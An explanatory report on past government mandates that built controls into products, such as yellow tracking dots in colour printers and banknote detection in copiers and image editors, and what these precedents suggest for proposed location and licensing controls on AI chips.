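# Precedents for governing technology through mandates on a few manufacturers, and what they show for AI chips

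## What a manufacturer mandate is, and why AI chips invite one

A manufacturer mandate is a government's demand, by law or by pressure, that the makers of a product build a given control into every unit they sell. Governments have obtained such controls in colour printers, copiers, video recorders, telephone equipment and smartphones, usually to prevent crimes that the product makes easier or to help the police investigate crimes. Researchers and US lawmakers now propose the same for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The control might make a chip report its approximate location, or stop working when its licence expires.

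The usual alternative to a manufacturer mandate is a rule on users. To prevent counterfeiting, a state can punish people who print fake money, or it can get copier makers to sell machines that will not copy banknotes. Punishment depends on catching the counterfeiter afterwards. A control in the copier, when it works, stops people whom nobody has caught or even suspected, but it also restricts every other owner, including the vast majority who would never have forged anything.

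### Why governments prefer to deal with few makers

Suppose five firms make nearly all of a product that millions of people own. To regulate the owners, a government has to find them, tell them the rule and check on them for as long as they keep the product. If it regulates the makers instead, it has only five parties to negotiate with, and it can inspect designs rather than owners. Every unit leaves the factory with the required control built in, and an owner who wants to remove it faces some effort or expense and perhaps some legal risk. The makers also benefit if the mandate binds all five, because none of them loses customers to a rival that left the control out.

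A single design decision by Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, could have covered all the chips it sold in the third quarter of 2025, about 1.03 million. That figure is the sum of the median estimates in *AI chip production*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing.

The argument for a manufacturer mandate has several weaknesses. It holds only until the device is sold, because the new owner may want the control gone and has years to work on removing it. Identical units share the same flaws, so a flaw that one person discovers can be used by every owner. Some suppliers, such as a foreign firm or an open-source project, may also be outside the mandate's reach, and if their products are good enough, the mandate merely redirects sales to them. Finally, when there are only a few manufacturers, each tends to have more power. A government can plausibly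 threaten to shut one copier firm among twenty out of the market, but a firm that supplies most of what the country needs has good reason to doubt that anybody would carry out that threat.

### Four forms of mandate

The precedents fall into four forms, according to what binds the maker.

| Form | What binds the makers | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature requires the control and attaches penalties | Wiretap capability in telephone equipment; copy-protection features required by law; theft locks on smartphones |
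| "Voluntary" arrangement under threat of regulation | No law requires the control, but makers expect one, or some other official sanction, if they refuse | Tracking dots in printers; banknote detection |
| Private licence backed by law | Makers need a licence to a technology, the licence requires the control, and the law punishes those who break it | HDCP, a copy-protection system for video connections |
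| Government purchasing | The state buys equipment with the control and counts on its orders to make that equipment the standard | The Clipper chip |

"Voluntary" is in quotation marks because an outsider can rarely tell whether a firm agreed or gave in, since the product is the same either way. HDCP fits the definition most loosely, because a private licensor makes the demand and the state backs the licence. It is included because it closely matches what a chip mandate would need technically, which is secret keys in a great many devices whose owners might want to extract them.

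### Compliance, circumvention and drift

To comply with a mandate, a manufacturer must ship the required feature, and the feature must work as the mandate requires. A manufacturer can ship a feature that falls short of the requirement, since if customers dislike a control, it has every reason to include it but little reason to make it work well. Certification records or teardowns of purchased units can show whether the feature is present, but only a test against the stated requirement can show whether it works, and public evidence of such tests is much scarcer.

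Circumvention is defeating or avoiding the mandated feature by breaking it, altering the device or buying a product without it. A published attack or a leaked key shows that the feature can be broken, but not that anyone outside a laboratory is doing so. Showing that requires evidence of trade, such as altered devices on sale, police seizures, or a shift in purchases towards suppliers the mandate doesn't cover.

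Drift is a change, after a feature is installed, in what people use it for, who may use it, or which products must carry it. Showing drift requires comparing a record of the feature's original purpose with later court filings, amended rules or released documents. Secret drift doesn't appear in these sources, so a feature with no documented drift may still have drifted.

### Keys, firmware and attestation

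Four technical terms recur in the proposals for AI chips.

Firmware is the low-level software that a maker installs in a device and runs underneath anything the owner loads. A device key is a secret number unique to one unit, which the owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed controls, reports that Nvidia fuses keys into the silicon of its H100, a widely used AI chip, during manufacture. The H100 also has secure boot, so it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it.

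Attestation is a device's signed statement about itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The device holds a private key, and an inspector receives the matching public key in advance. The device measures something about itself, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs the result with the private key. The inspector checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, the statement came from something that holds the device's private key, and nobody altered it on the way.

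The check does not establish that the measurement was right. If the owner can tamper with the part that measures, the chip will sign a false measurement, and if the owner can extract the private key, an ordinary computer can impersonate the chip. The check is therefore reliable only if the hardware can resist attacks by its owner. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, favours such features, but its working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) acknowledges that designers of commercial versions do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the device.

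A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports on or restricts how the owner uses the chip. Location verification, which checks that a chip is where its export approval requires it to be, is a reporting mechanism. Offline licensing is a restricting mechanism, in which the chip uses up a digital licence as it computes, then slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. O'Gara and colleagues count changes to firmware or drivers as hardware-enabled mechanisms if the changes build on security features already in the hardware. Such changes can take effect sooner because a maker can send an update to chips it has already sold, whereas a new circuit requires a new chip. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into the chip itself would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years until enough of the new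 chips are in service.

### How few makers of AI chips there are

For most AI chips, a company such as Nvidia designs the circuit, writes the firmware and sells the product, while a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC manufactures it under contract. A mandate would fall mainly on the designers, who decide what the chip does.

The table adds up Epoch AI's median estimates for the third quarter of 2025, the last full quarter in the dataset. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the H100's.

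| Designer | Computing power sold (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.37 million | 61% |
| Google | 0.80 million | 20% |
| Amazon | 0.39 million | 10% |
| AMD | 0.20 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.13 million | 3% |

These figures are estimates from financial reports and analysts' notes. The documentation, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, explains that the five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power but not all of it, that the Amazon figures are the least certain, and that most of the uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. Errors of that size could change the order at the bottom of the table, but Nvidia would still rank first.

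Four of the five companies are American, and together they supplied about 97 percent of the computing power in the table. A government worried about smuggling has even fewer companies to consider, because Google was the only direct customer for its own chips until 2026. Huawei is the obvious supplier that a US mandate would not bind.

Fabrication is more concentrated than design. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Market-share figures are a less direct measure because they combine advanced chips with cheap ones. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung at 5.9 percent and China's SMIC at 5.4 percent. IDC's *Foundry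 2.0* (2026), which defines the industry more broadly, forecasts a 44 percent share for TSMC in 2026. No other foundry produces competitive volumes at the leading edge, the newest processes with the smallest transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*.

Ansari argues that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls practicable is ending. TSMC's overall market share doesn't show this yet. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* has it rising from 69 percent at the end of 2024 to 73 percent in early 2026. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both released chips of the newest generation, called 2-nanometre, in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, so they are little evidence of who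 could replace TSMC in AI chips.

Growth strengthens the case for acting at the factory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months supply about 70 percent of today's total. If growth continued, a control built into every new chip would cover most of the world's AI computing power within about a year of its introduction, though it would take longer to reach most chips, since newer chips are faster. A year is much shorter than the four years in Ansari's survey, and designing the control would then be the slow part.

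Most AI computing power also belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. A rule on users could reach that share through those five companies. The argument for a mandate on manufacturers therefore has to rest on the remaining 29 percent, which is spread across buyers whom a government may not be able to identify.

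### Why policymakers want features on these chips

The main reason for interest in a mandate on AI chips is that neither the exporter nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China, but some buyers acquire chips lawfully and then divert them to users or countries that were not approved. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days to create, while investigators may need years to expose one and put it on the export blacklist. CNAS argues that officials who can't track chips resort to blanket rules that also burden harmless buyers. Chips that provided verifiable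 location data would let officials target the restrictions more precisely. Requiring this feature would also affect few chips, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, by a count that O'Gara and colleagues cite. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exports.

The US government could also offer chip designers relief from its own export rules in exchange for building in controls, an approach that doesn't quite fit any of the four forms. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for proposals for hardware features that could exempt a chip from those rules, and CNAS recommends building on that offer. A designer that wants to sell abroad might find this hard to refuse, so here too the arrangement would not be fully voluntary.

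Critics doubt that the market would stay concentrated under a mandate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, warns that buyers would turn to suppliers in Europe or Israel whose chips carry no American controls. That is a forecast, and no European or Israeli designer is yet among the five largest. A harder problem for the mandate's supporters is that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to the same paper. If so, even a near-monopolist did not know whom it was manufacturing for, and having only one manufacturer to watch was not enough to keep the chips from Huawei.

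### How far seven cases can be trusted

The seven precedents in the table of forms each involve a small number of makers, a control meant to go into every unit, and enough of a public record to judge compliance, circumvention and drift. Requiring a public record biases the sample. Proposals that officials and engineers dropped in private left little behind, so mandates that makers accepted are over-represented (the Clipper chip, which failed publicly, is the exception). Undiscovered arrangements are missing, and they may include both the most effective controls and the worst abuses. Researchers report the protections they break but seldom the ones they gave up on, which makes controls look more fragile than they are. These biases work in different directions and nobody can calculate their net effect, so the share of the seven that succeeded can't be used to estimate how often such mandates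 succeed. The cases can still show why makers went along and how controls failed or spread.

The precedents are also mostly American, and most concern consumer goods. Nvidia's recent AI chips cost around $40,000 each by Epoch AI's estimate, and a smuggler may handle thousands. A smuggler with that much at stake can afford to spend far more on defeating a control than a printer owner could.

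## Tracking dots in colour printers and copiers

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to every colour page. The dots are each about a tenth of a millimetre across, according to ScienceBlogs' *New information about the yellow dots code* (2018), so people rarely notice them on white paper. The pattern encodes the machine's serial number and, on some models, the date and time of printing. An investigator who reads the serial number can ask the maker or the shop for the buyer's name. According to Schneier on Security's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, no law requires makers to add the dots. Makers began adding them in the early 1990s, and few customers knew until journalists reported the practice in 2004.

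### How central banks and copier makers reached an arrangement

Most of the evidence about the origin of the dots comes from official documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through freedom-of-information requests to ten US agencies. One of them, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (2008), which prints US banknotes, released a set of documents in December 2008.

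Central banks wanted controls on colour copiers because they feared that people with no printing skills would start copying banknotes. In January 1993 the central banks of the G-10, a group of large industrial economies, joined with European banknote printers and Australia to set up Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2) to look for ways to reduce that risk. Armand (1995), the French official who chaired its steering committee, described the group's progress in a letter to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. SSG-2 had few manufacturers to persuade, because members of the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA) made every colour copier in the world at the time. SSG-2 brought them into the work at the Bank of Japan's suggestion.

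In 1995, SSG-2 was still negotiating for copiers that would recognise banknotes and refuse to copy them. But a system that let police trace a forged note to the copier that had produced it was already in operation. Armand credited the JBMA with developing this system "voluntarily".

It is hard to tell how voluntary the makers' agreement was. Armand's committee thought that legislation might become necessary, in particular a ban on importing colour copiers and scanners without adequate anti-counterfeiting systems, and it had asked a group of experts to study the legal questions. An import ban would have been a severe threat to an association of exporters. However, the tracing system was already working by then, and Armand's letter does not show that anyone had threatened a ban before the makers agreed to build it.

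American officials described the central banks' role differently. *ACD Steering Committee Meeting* (Ferguson, 1995), the minutes of a US committee on counterfeiting, records that SSG-2 had itself approved the development of two systems, a "finger print" and a "shut down pattern", and had proposed that each country consider a law requiring copiers to include the new features. If the fingerprint was the tracing system, as the name suggests, the central banks had at least endorsed it. EFF, relying on a 2004 article in the magazine PC World, traces the idea to a request from the US Secret Service, the agency that investigates counterfeiting. *Tracking dots in printers*, a history compiled from these papers and EU documents, says the JBMA proposed a "voluntary arrangement" to avoid compulsion, and dates the start of the system to about 1993. These accounts may all be true, since a maker can volunteer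 something that an official has already hinted at, but none of them establishes who first proposed the dots.

The makers were able to resist a request for a second banknote detector, which used microwaves. They had no experience with that technology in copiers and worried about compatibility, and SSG-2 acknowledged that fitting two detectors would make copiers more expensive. The dots were a much easier request, because a colour copier can already print yellow dots without a new part, and customers won't object to dots they can't see.

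It is also unclear how much counterfeiting came from copiers. The Secret Service told the US committee in July 1995 that people had passed $23 million in counterfeit money in the United States that fiscal year. It attributed 88 percent of this to foreign sources, mostly in Colombia. The figures don't separate copied notes from notes printed on a press, so they don't show how large a problem the makers were helping to solve.

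### The BITMAP software

The JBMA gave investigators a program called BITMAP to decode the marks. It came on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary PC with a scanner. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, an investigator scanned the suspect note, and BITMAP identified the maker of the machine. The disk came with a list of contacts, one at each maker, who could identify the individual copier. The JBMA's draft rules describe software that identifies the specific copier, so some versions may have identified both the maker and the copier.

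Until 1997 the JBMA paid for all of this. It then asked each country for 500,000 yen for the first upgrade and 200,000 yen for later ones, according to a letter from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) to the Secret Service. The association's draft budget, attached to the letter, projected 22 paying countries in 1998 and eight more in 1999. The budgeted expenses total 29 million yen over six years, a small sum for a service that police in 30 countries would use. The makers were to contribute 500,000 yen each and five million in total, which implies ten makers.

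*Tracking dots in printers* counts some 23 countries receiving the disks by 1998. The *Distribution list of the Tracing System* for that year has eleven typed entries, followed by a page of handwritten ones. Eight of the typed recipients are central banks or their printing works, and the other three are police forces: Morocco's Gendarmerie Royale, South Korea's National Police Agency and Norway's National Criminal Investigation Service. Morocco, South Korea, Latvia, Mexico and Cyprus are all on the list, but draft minutes circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998) show that none of them sent anybody to the SSG-2 meeting in Stockholm that June. The software had already spread beyond the countries that took part in the group's decisions.

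Some makers were slow to help. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing advised the Secret Service to take concerns about response times to the JBMA. At the Stockholm meeting, SSG-2 reminded its members to report quickly if they had trouble getting information from a copier maker. Neither document names a firm. The police depended on the maker's staff to look up the machine, so a maker could put dots on every page and still undermine the control.

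In its letter, the Bureau also mentions an "Add-Dot" tracing system, separate from BITMAP, but does not describe the marks that either system used. The common assumption that BITMAP decodes the yellow dots is therefore a plausible inference, not an established fact.

### What the papers prove about the makers

The released papers prove that central banks and the JBMA negotiated over controls on copiers, that a tracing system was working by July 1995, and that the JBMA supplied governments with software to use it. They don't prove that every maker took part. The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request*, which indexes the Bureau's release, includes no signed agreement between a government and a manufacturer. Most of the emails it lists are about press coverage of the central banks' separate system for blocking images of banknotes.

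In 2015, EFF added a warning to its *List of printers which do or do not display tracking dots*. It wrote that the papers suggested a secret agreement between governments and all major makers of colour laser printers, but that it still didn't know whether this was correct. In 2017 it added that all recent commercial models probably print some kind of tracking code, not necessarily in yellow dots. Finding no yellow dots on a printed page wouldn't refute that claim, because the printer might use a different mark.

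Visible dots were common in EFF's tests but far from universal. EFF found them on every Epson and Dell model it tested, but on none of the fourteen Oki models or four Samsung ones. Oki is Japanese, so whatever the JBMA arranged did not put visible yellow dots on every Japanese machine. Practice also differed within companies. All the Xerox DocuColor machines on EFF's list have dots, but almost none of the printers from the Phaser line, which Xerox took over from Tektronix, have them. Hewlett-Packard's Color LaserJet 4500 and 4550 had no dots, while the 4600, 4650 and 4700 did, which suggests that the company added them as it replaced older models.

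A fuller official list of participants may exist. The Secret Service answered a later request by naming the companies that cooperate with it, according to *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, a post by Dave_Minsky on the technology site Slashdot. Even a complete list would not show which printer models carry a code.

### Reading a page from a Xerox DocuColor

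In 2005 a team led by EFF worked out the code that Xerox used on its DocuColor machines by comparing test pages that supporters had sent in. Hackaday's *EFF reverses color laser printer fingerprints* (2005) reported that one member, Andrew "bunnie" Huang, modified a scanner to use blue light, which makes yellow dots look black, to speed up the work.

The DocuColor prints its dots in a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows high, and repeats the grid over the whole page. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, each column holds one binary number in the seven rows below the top row. These rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds the values of the rows that contain a dot. EFF's *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), a program that automates the reading, takes the minute from column 2, the hour from column 5, and the day, month and year from columns 6, 7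 and 8. The serial number is in columns 11 to 14, which hold two digits each and are read from right to left.

The top row and the leftmost column hold parity dots, which help catch reading errors. If a column would have an even number of dots, the machine adds one in the top row to make the number odd. Dots in the leftmost column do the same for each row below the top one.

Before the team understood the code, EFF published the raw pattern from a test page that it had printed on a DocuColor 12 in a San Francisco copy shop. The guide's rules now make that pattern readable:

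| Column | Rows that contain a dot | Sum | Parity dot in top row | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32, 16, 2 | 50 | No | Minute |
| 5 | 8, 4 | 12 | Yes | Hour |
| 6 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | No | Day |
| 7 | 4, 2 | 6 | Yes | Month |
| 8 | 4, 1 | 5 | Yes | Year |
| 13 | 4, 1 | 5 | Yes | Serial digits 05 |
| 12 | 16, 8, 4 | 28 | No | Serial digits 28 |
| 11 | 32, 16, 8, 1 | 57 | Yes | Serial digits 57 |

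The machine printed the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, if its clock was right. That date is plausible, since the paper that reproduces the pattern cites news articles that EFF's researchers consulted on 6 June 2005. The machine's serial number is 052857, or 21052857 if the model also uses column 14, which holds 21 on this page.

If someone reading this page overlooks the dot for 32 in column 2, the minute comes out as 18 instead of 50. But column 2 then has two dots, an even number, and the row for 32 has four dots instead of five. The mistake must be where that column and row cross, so the program restores the dot and recovers the right minute. If more than one column or more than one row has the wrong parity, the program can't locate the wrong dots and warns the user instead.

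Peter Buck, a Dutch researcher whose thesis ScienceBlogs summarised in 2018, found that column 10 shows whether a page was printed or copied. The machine fills the column when it prints a document and leaves it empty, apart from the parity dot, when it copies one. Earlier readers of the dots had taken the column for a separator. Column 10 is full on the page from the copy shop, as expected for a printed test sheet.

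The DocuColor code is not encrypted, so only secrecy protected it until outsiders had compared enough pages to read it. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could do so, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. The code also doesn't prove that a page is genuine. Its parity check catches a misread dot but not a forged pattern, so someone who can print yellow dots could in principle put another machine's serial number on a page. Signed attestation is meant to prevent this kind of forgery.

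Other makers' codes may reveal less. Buck also decoded a pattern that HP, Kyocera, Lexmark and Ricoh use. ScienceBlogs reported that it contains the time of printing, but a reader commented on the post, quoting a line from the thesis that concludes it does not. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), slides from a talk, notes that only machines that track the date and time, usually expensive ones, can encode them.

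### From a serial number to a buyer

The dots identify a machine, and investigators need sales records to connect it with a person. According to EFF, an investigator usually reads the maker and serial number from the page, then goes to the maker or the distributor that sold the machine, and the distributor looks up the buyer's name in its customer database. *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), from EDRi, an association of European digital-rights groups, reports that Dutch police acknowledged that year that they traced printers through the chain of vendors in this way.

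Firms can hold the records that link a printer to a delivery address without knowing about the dots. OUT-LAW, a legal news service, asked the British online retailer dabs.com about them in 2005. A spokesperson was unaware that printers marked their pages, but confirmed that the company logged serial numbers as products left its warehouse and could use a serial number to find the delivery address.

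Sales records identify the first buyer, who may have sold the printer or may share it with hundreds of people. The DocuColor 12 in the example stood in a copy shop, so Xerox's records could lead an investigator to the shop but not to the customer. The shop would then have to work out who was using the machine, and the encoded time of 12:50 would help.

No law limited the use of the dots, so the manufacturer was also the main check on it. Peter Crean, a senior researcher at Xerox, told EFF that the company considered each Secret Service request separately and identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency. EFF could not verify this and pointed out that the government might obtain a whole customer database and stop making individual requests.

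### The Dresden study and current printers

In 2018 computer scientists at the Technical University of Dresden published the broadest test of the dots. They examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* reports that they found four previously unknown patterns, which hold 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits. In the abstract of their paper, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018) claim only one new pattern. They also state that nearly all modern colour laser printers print the dots.

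The Dresden team found no tracking codes on printers from Brother, Samsung or Tektronix. The Samsung and Tektronix results largely match EFF's, but EFF and a volunteer had each seen dots on a Brother model. The tests may have covered different models, or Brother may have changed its practice. Some of the Dresden prints came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so part of the sample was already old when the study appeared.

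Manufacturers have done little to clarify which of their current printers carry a code. When the Dresden researchers asked them, most declined to comment. One referred the researchers to Germany's central bank and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, but neither could offer any insight. EFF no longer updates its list. Buyers can check a page from a current printer for yellow dots under blue light, but a page with no visible dots may still be traceable.

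An owner can avoid the known dots by using a colour inkjet or printing in black and white. EFF's researchers found no sign that colour inkjets add the dots, and colour lasers usually leave them off black-and-white pages. The Dresden team also published a free tool for colour laser printers. It recognises the pattern on a scanned page and adds dots in other positions that the pattern could use, so that the code no longer makes sense. It can only mask patterns that somebody has found. Neither TU Dresden nor The Register reports that a counterfeiter has used it.

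### How the use of the dots spread

The central banks justified the tracing system as a way to catch people who copied banknotes. The JBMA's draft terms of 1997 described the software's purpose more broadly, as supporting criminal investigations, and let each country decide whether to pass it on to other agencies. The official who received the disk had to promise to keep it out of the hands of criminals, but did not have to promise to use it only for banknote cases.

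By 2004 Dutch railway police were using the marks to investigate a large train-ticket forgery operation, according to another PC World article cited by EFF. The range of machines that printed them had also grown. The SSG-2 papers from the 1990s discuss tracing for colour copiers, and EFF later found dots on ordinary office laser printers.

The best-documented expansion took place at Europol, the EU's police agency, and *Tracking dots in printers* describes it using EU papers. In 2000 Europol reported work on a "bitmap register" for forgeries made on traceable copiers. In 2003 the Council of the European Union agreed to fund a central BITMAP database at Europol, which would include personal data about companies and people connected with the cases. The proposal described the technology so vaguely that the ministers may not have understood what they were paying for. By 2007 Europol was handling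 more tracing requests about documents than about forged euros. By 2009 it was decoding marks for other countries itself and training their police, including Russian officers.

The history includes no numbers for the 2007 comparison and no description of the documents. Tracing forged identity papers would be a modest extension of tracing forged money, but tracing anonymous political leaflets would be a much larger one. The comparison is therefore good evidence that investigators used the dots for more than banknotes, but not that they used them against political speech.

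Public objections did not lead to rules. EDRi reports that after the Dutch police confirmed they used the dots, the minister of economic affairs told parliament that manufacturers should inform their customers, but he did not require them to. TU Dresden reports that the European Parliament concluded that the dots might violate the right to protection of personal data.

### The Reality Winner case

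Commentators often cite Reality Winner, an employee of a US military contractor who leaked classified material to the news site The Intercept, as proof that governments use the dots against whistleblowers. Three accounts link the dots to her case, but none cites a court record or an investigator. ScienceBlogs repeats press reports that investigators caught her by using the dots to identify the printer. TU Dresden writes that the dots reportedly led to her identification and conviction, and The Register writes that the technique "helped to sink" her.

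Readable dots on a leaked page could reveal which printer produced it and when, but investigators may have found the person another way. An employer that records who prints classified files can list suspects without looking at the dots. Unless evidence from the investigation shows that investigators used the dots, the case should count only as an illustration of what they could expose.

### Whether the dots caught counterfeiters

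There is little evidence that the dots caught counterfeiters, although police in many countries have used the system since the 1990s. Armand told Greenspan in 1995 that tracing considerably increased the chance of catching counterfeiters, but gave no cases. The JBMA claimed in 1997 that its software had proved effective, but in the same document it asked governments to start paying for it. That year, according to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, SSG-2's working party judged the proposed fees reasonable partly because of the "limited usage of the software", which suggests that tracing was not yet catching many counterfeiters.

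Later use was probably heavier. Europol is unlikely to have built a central service and trained foreign police if nobody had found the marks useful, and the Dutch ticket investigation shows that the method could provide leads in a real case. But these are records of requests and investigations, and none includes a number of arrests or convictions. They also don't show how many people decided not to copy banknotes because they feared the police would trace them. That number must have been small for the first decade, because hardly anyone outside the police, the central banks and the makers knew that copiers left a trace.

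## Banknote detection in copiers, scanners and image software

Tracking dots help the police only after somebody has printed a forged note. The same central banks also wanted equipment that would not reproduce banknotes at all. By 2002 modern colour copiers searched each page for a pattern of small rings and would not copy a note that had it. Soon afterwards, image editors, scanners and home printers began to use another method, the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). It detects a digital watermark, a faint, regular change to the printed design that software can find but people don't notice.

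### The rings on banknotes

The Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn was experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes when he found that the notes shared a group of five circles, each about a millimetre across. He described them on a single slide, *The EURion Constellation* (2002). The name combines EUR, the currency code for the euro, with Orion, the constellation the circles reminded him of.

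The circles are usually yellow, sometimes green or orange. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so yellow circles stand out in the blue channel of a scanned image. A copier can find them with a matched filter, a routine that compares every spot on the page with a template of one circle. The copier then checks whether five of the matches form the right pattern.

According to *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, a mailing-list post from June 2004, the five rings on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to make one copier indicate that it had found currency. Anyone could therefore have stopped that copier from copying their own document by printing the rings on it.

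The post attributes the rings to Omron, a Japanese electronics company, but calls this hearsay. The minutes of a June 1998 meeting in Stockholm, which Armand chaired for the central banks' study group, SSG-2, offer some support. Omron had developed a checking system for banknote press rooms and offered it at 5 million yen per unit if the central banks bought 20. The minutes also mention "common marks" that euro notes would carry. These are probably the rings, though the minutes don't describe them. SSG-2 owned the marks, so any company could develop a product to recognise them.

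### What Photoshop responds to

Adobe Photoshop and a competing editor, Paint Shop Pro, also began to reject pictures of money, but their detection did not depend on the rings. Steven Murdoch, another Cambridge computer scientist, showed this in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), a web page of test results that contradicted observers' initial assumption. He prepared a picture of part of a £10 note that included all its known rings, and the software did not detect it as currency. When he included one more column of pixels at the right edge, the software detected it, and still did after he blanked out the rings. Both editors also refused a piece of a $20 note that had no complete ring pattern.

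Murdoch also ruled out a simple count of colours, because the software accepted a tiled version of the $20 image that had the same distribution of colours as the original. The two editors agreed on every borderline image, which suggested that they contained the same code. In that code he found the text "DMRC", the stock-market symbol of Digimarc, an Oregon company that specialises in watermarks. Digimarc (2022) confirmed its role by announcing an extension of its agreement with the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), as SSG-2 is now called.

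In *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, Murdoch and Laurie (2004) followed the detector's code in a debugger, a tool that shows a program's intermediate results. The detector splits the image into segments, sharpens them and applies a frequency transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of repeating patterns. It compares each value with the average of its neighbours, which makes regular patterns stand out from the background. It then changes the coordinates in a way programmers often use to recognise a pattern at a different size or angle. Finally, it compares the results with fixed thresholds.

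The detector could recognize a £20 note from a piece as small as 319 by 319 pixels, about 1.5 percent of the area of Murdoch's scan. But modest distortions defeated it. Rotating the image by about 11 degrees, shrinking it to 80 percent or changing its proportions by a tenth was enough to prevent detection of one section of the note. Murdoch never managed to produce a false alarm, and he concluded that the designers preferred missing a banknote to rejecting an innocent picture.

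### From a research contract to Photoshop CS

The central banks had hired Digimarc well before they announced anything. By the Stockholm meeting of 1998, SSG-2 had paid for a first phase of research, due to finish that November, and had provisionally budgeted another $1.5 million for the following year. Digimarc explained that software could intervene when a user scanned a note, opened the file or printed it. The members liked the idea but did not know whether the software would withstand hackers or how quickly it would spread. They also wanted to avoid committing to open-ended royalties.

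In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks formally authorised SSG-2 to develop a system to combat counterfeiting done with personal computers. The Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) said that the group was already approaching manufacturers and software developers, and called on the industry to support the system. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money* reported that anyone who tried to copy a note would be "referred to a website". The finished software did this through an error message that linked to the central banks' page on the laws about reproducing money.

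The group gave its code to companies free of charge, according to GCN, an American publication on government technology. The group kept the source code and the method secret even from the firms that built the detector into their products. In January 2004 a Federal Reserve spokeswoman declined to tell GCN how many firms had done so, because of confidentiality agreements. Adobe introduced the detector in Photoshop CS in October 2003. The group had asked Adobe not to publicise it, and the public found out only in January 2004. Adobe said it was not the first software company to use the system. By the end of 2004 Murdoch and Laurie could also name Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software as products that used it.

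### Why firms agreed without a law

In a March 2004 statement, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group said leading manufacturers had joined voluntarily because they recognised the harm counterfeits cause. That may be true, but the terms also made agreeing easy. The code was free, and the group promised that customers would not notice any difference in performance. Secrecy also helped, because customers who didn't know about the detector wouldn't switch to a competitor to avoid it.

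A request that involved new hardware met more resistance. The developers of the second copier detector had switched to radio waves by June 1998, but they still had to convince the Japanese copier makers that the detector would work.

Adobe could also bargain over how the software behaved. It said publicly that it had turned down earlier versions because they rejected too many legitimate images. A software company has good reason to insist on a detector that misses more banknotes, because false alarms annoy its paying customers and missed banknotes do it no harm. Murdoch's results are what one would expect after such a negotiation.

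European officials did want a law. From October to December 2003, the European Central Bank (ECB) consulted on requiring "counterfeit deterrence technology" in any equipment or software sold in the EU that could capture or manipulate digital images for counterfeiting. Murdoch and Laurie quote the proposal. The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery* reports that the ECB was still pressing for such rules in August 2004 and wanted them to bind importers as well as manufacturers.

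The EU seems never to have adopted them. The European Central Bank's *Anti-counterfeiting* page still describes the system as one that hardware and software producers adopted voluntarily. The consultation opened in the month Photoshop CS appeared, too late to explain Adobe's decision, though central bankers may have privately raised the possibility of a law earlier. The threat remained after the consultation. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* page warns that a number of countries are considering "legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions". For a company that already has the free code, agreeing is an inexpensive way to avoid all three.

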